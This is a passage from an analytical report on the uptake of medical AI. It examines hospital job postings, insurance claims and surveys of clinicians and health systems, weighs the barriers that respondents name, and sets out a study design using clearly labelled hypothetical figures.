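The 2026 agreements are less than a year old, so it is too soon to judge their effect on uptake. HCA could provide a better test, because it uses the same scheduling program, Timpani, in hospitals with and without a union. It could compare when each hospital started using Timpani, how often managers corrected its schedules and how many nurses left. It could also compare hours of training, since the published descriptions of these contracts emphasise safeguards and staffing much more than retraining. The 2024 contracts run for three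 years, so National Nurses United can ask for those figures when it bargains with HCA again in 2027.

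## National figures on uptake and its barriers

Nobody records every use of medical AI, so national estimates rely on job advertisements, insurance claims and surveys. Estimates for the United States range from under 3% of hospitals to 81% of physicians, but these figures come from different years and measure different things.

### Job advertisements from 2015 to 2018

Hospitals that want to build their own AI have to hire people with the skills to do it, so their job postings can be used to measure early adoption. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, in *Machine Learning in Healthcare?*, examined 1,840,784 online postings by 4,556 US hospitals. Only 1,479 postings, or about 1 in 1,250, asked for skills in AI, machine learning or natural language processing, and they came from 126 hospitals. In finance and insurance the rate was about 1 in 174. Of 20 industries, only construction ranked below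 health care, according to Goldfarb and Teodoridis. In a more recent analysis of job postings, Lightcast's *Healthcare Is Not Immune to AI Disruptions*, health care ranks below construction.

The table breaks the hospital postings down by type of job. The rates are approximate because the shares are rounded.

| Type of job | Share of all postings | AI postings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 60% | 105 | 1 in 10,500 |
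| Administrative | 34% | 965 | 1 in 650 |
| Research | 6% | 409 | 1 in 270 |

Job advertisements show which hospitals were building AI, but not which ones bought it. A hospital that switched on Epic's first sepsis model in 2018 did not need to hire a machine-learning specialist. Advertisements also don't show whether the new employee's work was ever used in patient care.

Larger hospitals and those in larger counties were more likely to advertise for AI skills, as with electronic records. The odds that a posting asked for AI skills were about 2.3 times as high at hospitals that pay doctors a salary instead of a fee for each service than at other hospitals, after adjustment for size, location and other factors. Hospitals that pay salaries also tend to leave more decisions to professional managers and fewer to doctors.

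Goldfarb and colleagues consider two explanations for this pattern. Professional managers may be better at introducing new technology, or the people in charge may avoid technology that threatens their own jobs, which would give salaried managers less reason than doctors to resist clinical AI. The researchers lean towards the second. Teaching hospitals, which people often regard as better, were no more likely to advertise for AI skills, so quality did not seem to be the reason. The link with salaries also disappeared for research jobs, where AI would help a doctor rather than replace one.

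Neither argument is strong. The estimate for teaching hospitals was so imprecise that their true odds could have been anything from a third of other hospitals' to nearly three times as high. The link with salaries looks strongest for administrative jobs, and billing software poses little threat to doctors, so the link fits the management explanation at least as well. Goldfarb and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and point out that a proper test would need the occupation of the person who decided to hire, which the advertisements do not give.

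Estimates of how many US hospitals have adopted AI vary with the measure used. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found that 27% had done so based on an American Hospital Association survey about hospital operations, 14% based on employees with AI skills, and 8% based on research publications. *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Abdul Baten) found 18.7%, or 1,107 hospitals, using the association's 2022 data. Those 1,107 hospitals would be 27% of about 4,100, so the two analyses may differ mainly in whether their totals include hospitals that did not answer the survey.

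PYMNTS's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the Healthcare Industry* (2025) compares the survey's 27% for 2022 with the 2.8% from job advertisements and reports a significant increase. Adoption surely rose, but part of the tenfold difference comes from using a questionnaire instead of job advertisements. The 14% of hospitals with AI-skilled employees is more comparable to the older figure.

### Insurance claims

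Researchers can count how often providers charge for an AI service when a billing code exists only for that service. In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of such codes from the American Medical Association's publications and insurers' policies. They left out codes for laboratories' proprietary tests and codes that also cover products without AI, such as the one for computer-aided detection on mammograms.

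That left 16 procedures, at a time when the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. Only four of the 16 appeared more than 1,000 times in 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023, and two did not appear at all. This is partly because the codes were new, with a median age of about a year.

Two later studies give yearly totals. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers claims for about 16 million commercially insured adults, and Manatt's study covers national Medicare claims.

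| Measure | 2018 | 2023 | 2023 as a multiple of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services, commercial insurance | 335 | 6,939 | 21 |
| AI claims, Medicare | 4,135 | 157,956 | 38 |
| Patients with an AI service, Medicare | 2,582 | 104,769 | 41 |

The commercial figures show growth of nearly 2,000%, which is correct but misleading because it started from only 335 services in a population of millions. Over the six years, 8,272 of the 15,994,063 patients had an AI service, or about 1 in 1,900. Medicare covers roughly 66 million people, and about 1 in 630 of them had an AI service in 2023. If the number of Medicare patients with an AI service kept growing at the same average rate, slightly more than doubling every year, it would reach one in ten of those covered in about 2029.

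That projection is probably too generous, because the Medicare total jumped in the third quarter of 2023 for a reason that may be temporary. Manatt suggests that the cause may have been a Mayo Clinic trial of software that looks for weak heart function in an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The code for that software took effect only in January 2023, yet almost 40,000 patients had the test that year, more than a third of all Medicare patients with an AI service.

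The trial may also explain some of the difference between states. Minnesota, where Mayo is based, had nearly 13,000 patients with an AI service per million Medicare beneficiaries, while Vermont had 136. The FDA's rules are the same in both states, so device authorisation can't explain this almost hundredfold gap. Payment might explain a little of it, because Medicare's regional contractors set their own prices for every code on Manatt's list except the one for AI eye exams.

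One heart test accounts for three quarters of the AI services in the commercial data. Software such as HeartFlow's builds a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries from a CT scan and calculates how well blood flows through them. Doctors use the test to diagnose coronary artery disease and judge its severity.

The test had several advantages over the AI eye exam. Its billing code arrived in 2018, about three years before the next group of AI codes. Medicare set a national price of $930.34 for it in November 2021, about 20 times what it paid for the eye exam. The software works from a scan the radiology department can already do, so a clinic does not need to find a dark room or teach a medical assistant to use a new camera. The claims data cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

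Claims also leave out most of the AI covered in this report. Of the American tools in the earlier cases, only the eye exam has its own billing code, so these counts would not include alerts from Epic's sepsis models, AI scribes, HCA's scheduling program or Doctronic's renewals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed software inside medical devices or records systems, and Manatt counted only outpatient professional claims. The totals are best read as a minimum, and they measure billing for AI more than its use.

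For the same reason, the claims are weak evidence of who benefits. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of patients with an AI service had a preferred provider plan, which offers a wide choice of doctors, and 12% had a more restrictive health maintenance organisation plan. They suggest that restrictive plans may limit the use of AI. But they don't report how many people belonged to each type of plan overall, so preferred provider plans may just have had more members.

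### What clinicians and hospitals report

Surveys can cover software that never produces a bill. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gave US physicians a list of 17 uses of AI, and 72% had incorporated at least one into their practice. Another 9% were unsure what AI their practice offered, and the report includes them in its 81% figure for "awareness or use". The report therefore does not quite support the most quoted result of 2026, that 81% of US physicians use AI, up from 38% in 2023.

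The association's figure of 66% for 2024 has the same flaw, since it combined 48% who used AI with 18% who were unsure. The share who named a use still rose very fast, from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. However, the physicians volunteered to take part, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

Most of this use involves text. About 39% of physicians used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, and 28% used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A doctor can start using AI to summarise research without changing anyone else's job, which may be one reason this use has spread so quickly.

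Twenter (2026), in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, reported that daily AI use among nurses had reached 32%. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* gives the same figure for nurses who use generative AI several times a day, up from 16% in 2025. Including those who use it once a day brings the share to 44%.

Wolters Kluwer sells software to clinicians. Its survey covered only 355 clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. If about half were nurses, the 32% figure has a margin of error of around seven percentage points.

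Other surveys differ on how many nurses use AI at work. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) gives 44%, up from 15% a year earlier. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* describes a survey by the publisher Elsevier in 118 countries, in which 41% of nurses and 57% of physicians used AI at work.

| Survey | Nurses who answered | Use AI at work |
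|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | Some of 355 US clinicians | 82% |
| McKinsey | 521 in the US | 77% |
| Incredible Health | 2,240 in the US | 44% |
| Elsevier, in TechTarget | 692 worldwide | 41% |

The two highest figures treat everyone who did not report "never" or "no use" as a user. The Wolters Kluwer survey would therefore include a nurse who asked a chatbot about a drug twice last year. The companies also recruited their respondents in different ways. Because the figures vary so widely, the direction of change is a safer guide than any single figure.

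Regular, heavy use is much rarer. About 10% of the nurses in McKinsey's survey were what it calls superusers, and about 2% said AI was part of everything they did. Superusers made up 21% of nurses in physician practices and 5% in acute care hospitals. McKinsey thinks some workflows, technology budgets or organisational structures may suit AI better than others.

Hospital surveys show the same drop from some use to extensive use. According to Garewal, 75% of 120 US health systems surveyed in 2026 were using AI or planning to, though the figure is sometimes described as use alone. Half ran three or more applications. In a Deloitte survey that Garewal cites, about 30% of health systems used generative AI at scale in some areas, and 2% used it throughout the organisation.

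The wording of a survey question can more than double the reported uptake. In 2025, 80% of health systems were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI for billing and related work. In a later survey that counted only those using it, the figure was 37%.

### What people name as barriers

The most detailed ranking of barriers comes from Nigeria. Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues (2026), in *Prepared or Unprepared?*, surveyed 761 health professionals, including physicians, nurses, radiographers, pharmacists and administrative staff, between December 2025 and March 2026. Respondents most often named lack of training (84.7%), followed by poor infrastructure, such as unreliable power (71.1%), the cost of AI tools (61.0%) and fear of job loss (60.6%). The absence of clear rules ranked ninth (41.3%), and resistance among staff ranked last (38.0%).

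Rabiu and colleagues conclude that the workforce is willing to use AI but not ready to. They recruited through professional networks and social media and asked respondents to share the survey, so people already interested in AI were probably over-represented, which could make resistance look weaker than it is. The ranking of barriers is also a poor guide to hospitals in richer countries because Nigeria's power supply is unreliable.

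In the McKinsey survey, US nurses, by contrast, were most often concerned about the accuracy of AI's output (33%). Lack of knowledge fell from their third most common concern in 2024 (36%) to their sixth in 2026 (22%). McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* reports that nurses most often thought protection of patients' data and evidence that AI improves care would ease their concerns, at 54% each. Clear guidelines and regulations followed at 49%, and 39% named better training.

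Managers tend to cite organisational problems. The Digital Medicine Society's *3 Key Insights for the 2026 Health AI Horizon* reports a 2025 survey, carried out with Google, of 2,041 people in 90 countries who work in or around health care. The most common barriers were fitting AI into the workflow (72%), unclear direction from leaders (68%), and limited staff capacity and training (61%). Among executives, 87% considered the lack of guidelines at least a moderately important barrier. The society offers courses on AI, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of skills.

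When the World Health Organization surveyed governments in its European region in 2025, the barrier they named most often was legal uncertainty. It is not surprising that governments, which write laws, and nurses, who check alerts, each name the problem closest to their own work.

Nurses who want clear regulations and executives who complain about missing guidelines are asking for more rules, though their answers are easy to misread as objections to regulation. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them more likely to adopt AI, clear rules on liability came first, followed by more monitoring of products after sale and more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA. These answers offer little support for the idea that clinicians see heavy regulation as the main obstacle, though companies trying to sell the tools might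 answer differently.

### Why a named barrier may not be the cause

People can believe that something holds AI back even if it has little effect on what they do. In the Nigerian survey, 63.0% of respondents felt adequately prepared to use AI, while 84.7% named lack of training as a barrier. The shares total 147.7%, so at least 47.7% of respondents gave both answers. Many of them were presumably thinking of their colleagues or repeating a common view.

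Similarly, most respondents named fear of job loss, but it had almost no correlation with their scores for willingness to adopt AI (−0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). The survey measured only attitudes and did not track whether anyone went on to use a tool.

The 2026 survey of American physicians gives another reason for doubt. In it, 92% wanted more training in AI, 27% had received none from any source, and only 11% of the rest had received a lot. Use still rose to 72%. Lack of training evidently did not stop physicians from adopting text tools, although it may have led them to use the tools badly. It could matter much more for taking retinal photographs or sedating patients.

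Survey results also depend on the answers offered. Physicians asked about regulatory actions could not have ranked training first, because it was not an option. Respondents who have never used a tool can only guess what would go wrong. For example, a clinic without a billing code for its software will complain about payment, and may discover only after it gets the code that nobody has time to run the software.

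To find out whether a supposed barrier reduces uptake, researchers would have to compare places that differ in that barrier but are otherwise similar. If 85% of staff cite training as a barrier both at hospitals that use a tool heavily and at hospitals that hardly use it, the complaint does not explain the difference in use.

A better study would vary the rules and the staff support separately. Suppose some states let medical assistants order an ultrasound after a positive result from the imaginary heart-sound software, while others still require a physician to order it. Within each state, researchers randomly choose half the clinics to receive training and paid staff time. The table gives made-up figures for the share of eligible patients tested a year later.

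| | No extra support | Training and staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Physician must order the scan | 5% | 7% |
| Assistant may order the scan | 8% | 30% |

In this example, changing the rule alone raises use by 3 percentage points and support alone raises it by 2, but the two together raise it by 25. A survey question asking staff to name the main barrier would have no right answer, because each change has little effect without the other. Other results are just as possible. If support raised use to 30% whether or not the rule changed, the rule would hardly matter.

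Researchers could not assign state laws at random, so they would have to follow clinics before and after a state changed its rule and compare them with similar clinics in states that did not. Because few states are likely to change the same rule at once, the estimated effect of the rule would be less certain than that of training. Training is more practical to randomize, since a health system could introduce it in random order, as the University of Wisconsin did when it gave practitioners an AI scribe.

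The study would also need a better measure of uptake than any of the national figures. Researchers could use software logs to count how many eligible patients had the test and how often staff acted on the result, whether or not anyone billed for it. The study would have to run for several years because, as with electronic records, the first year or two may not be representative of later years.
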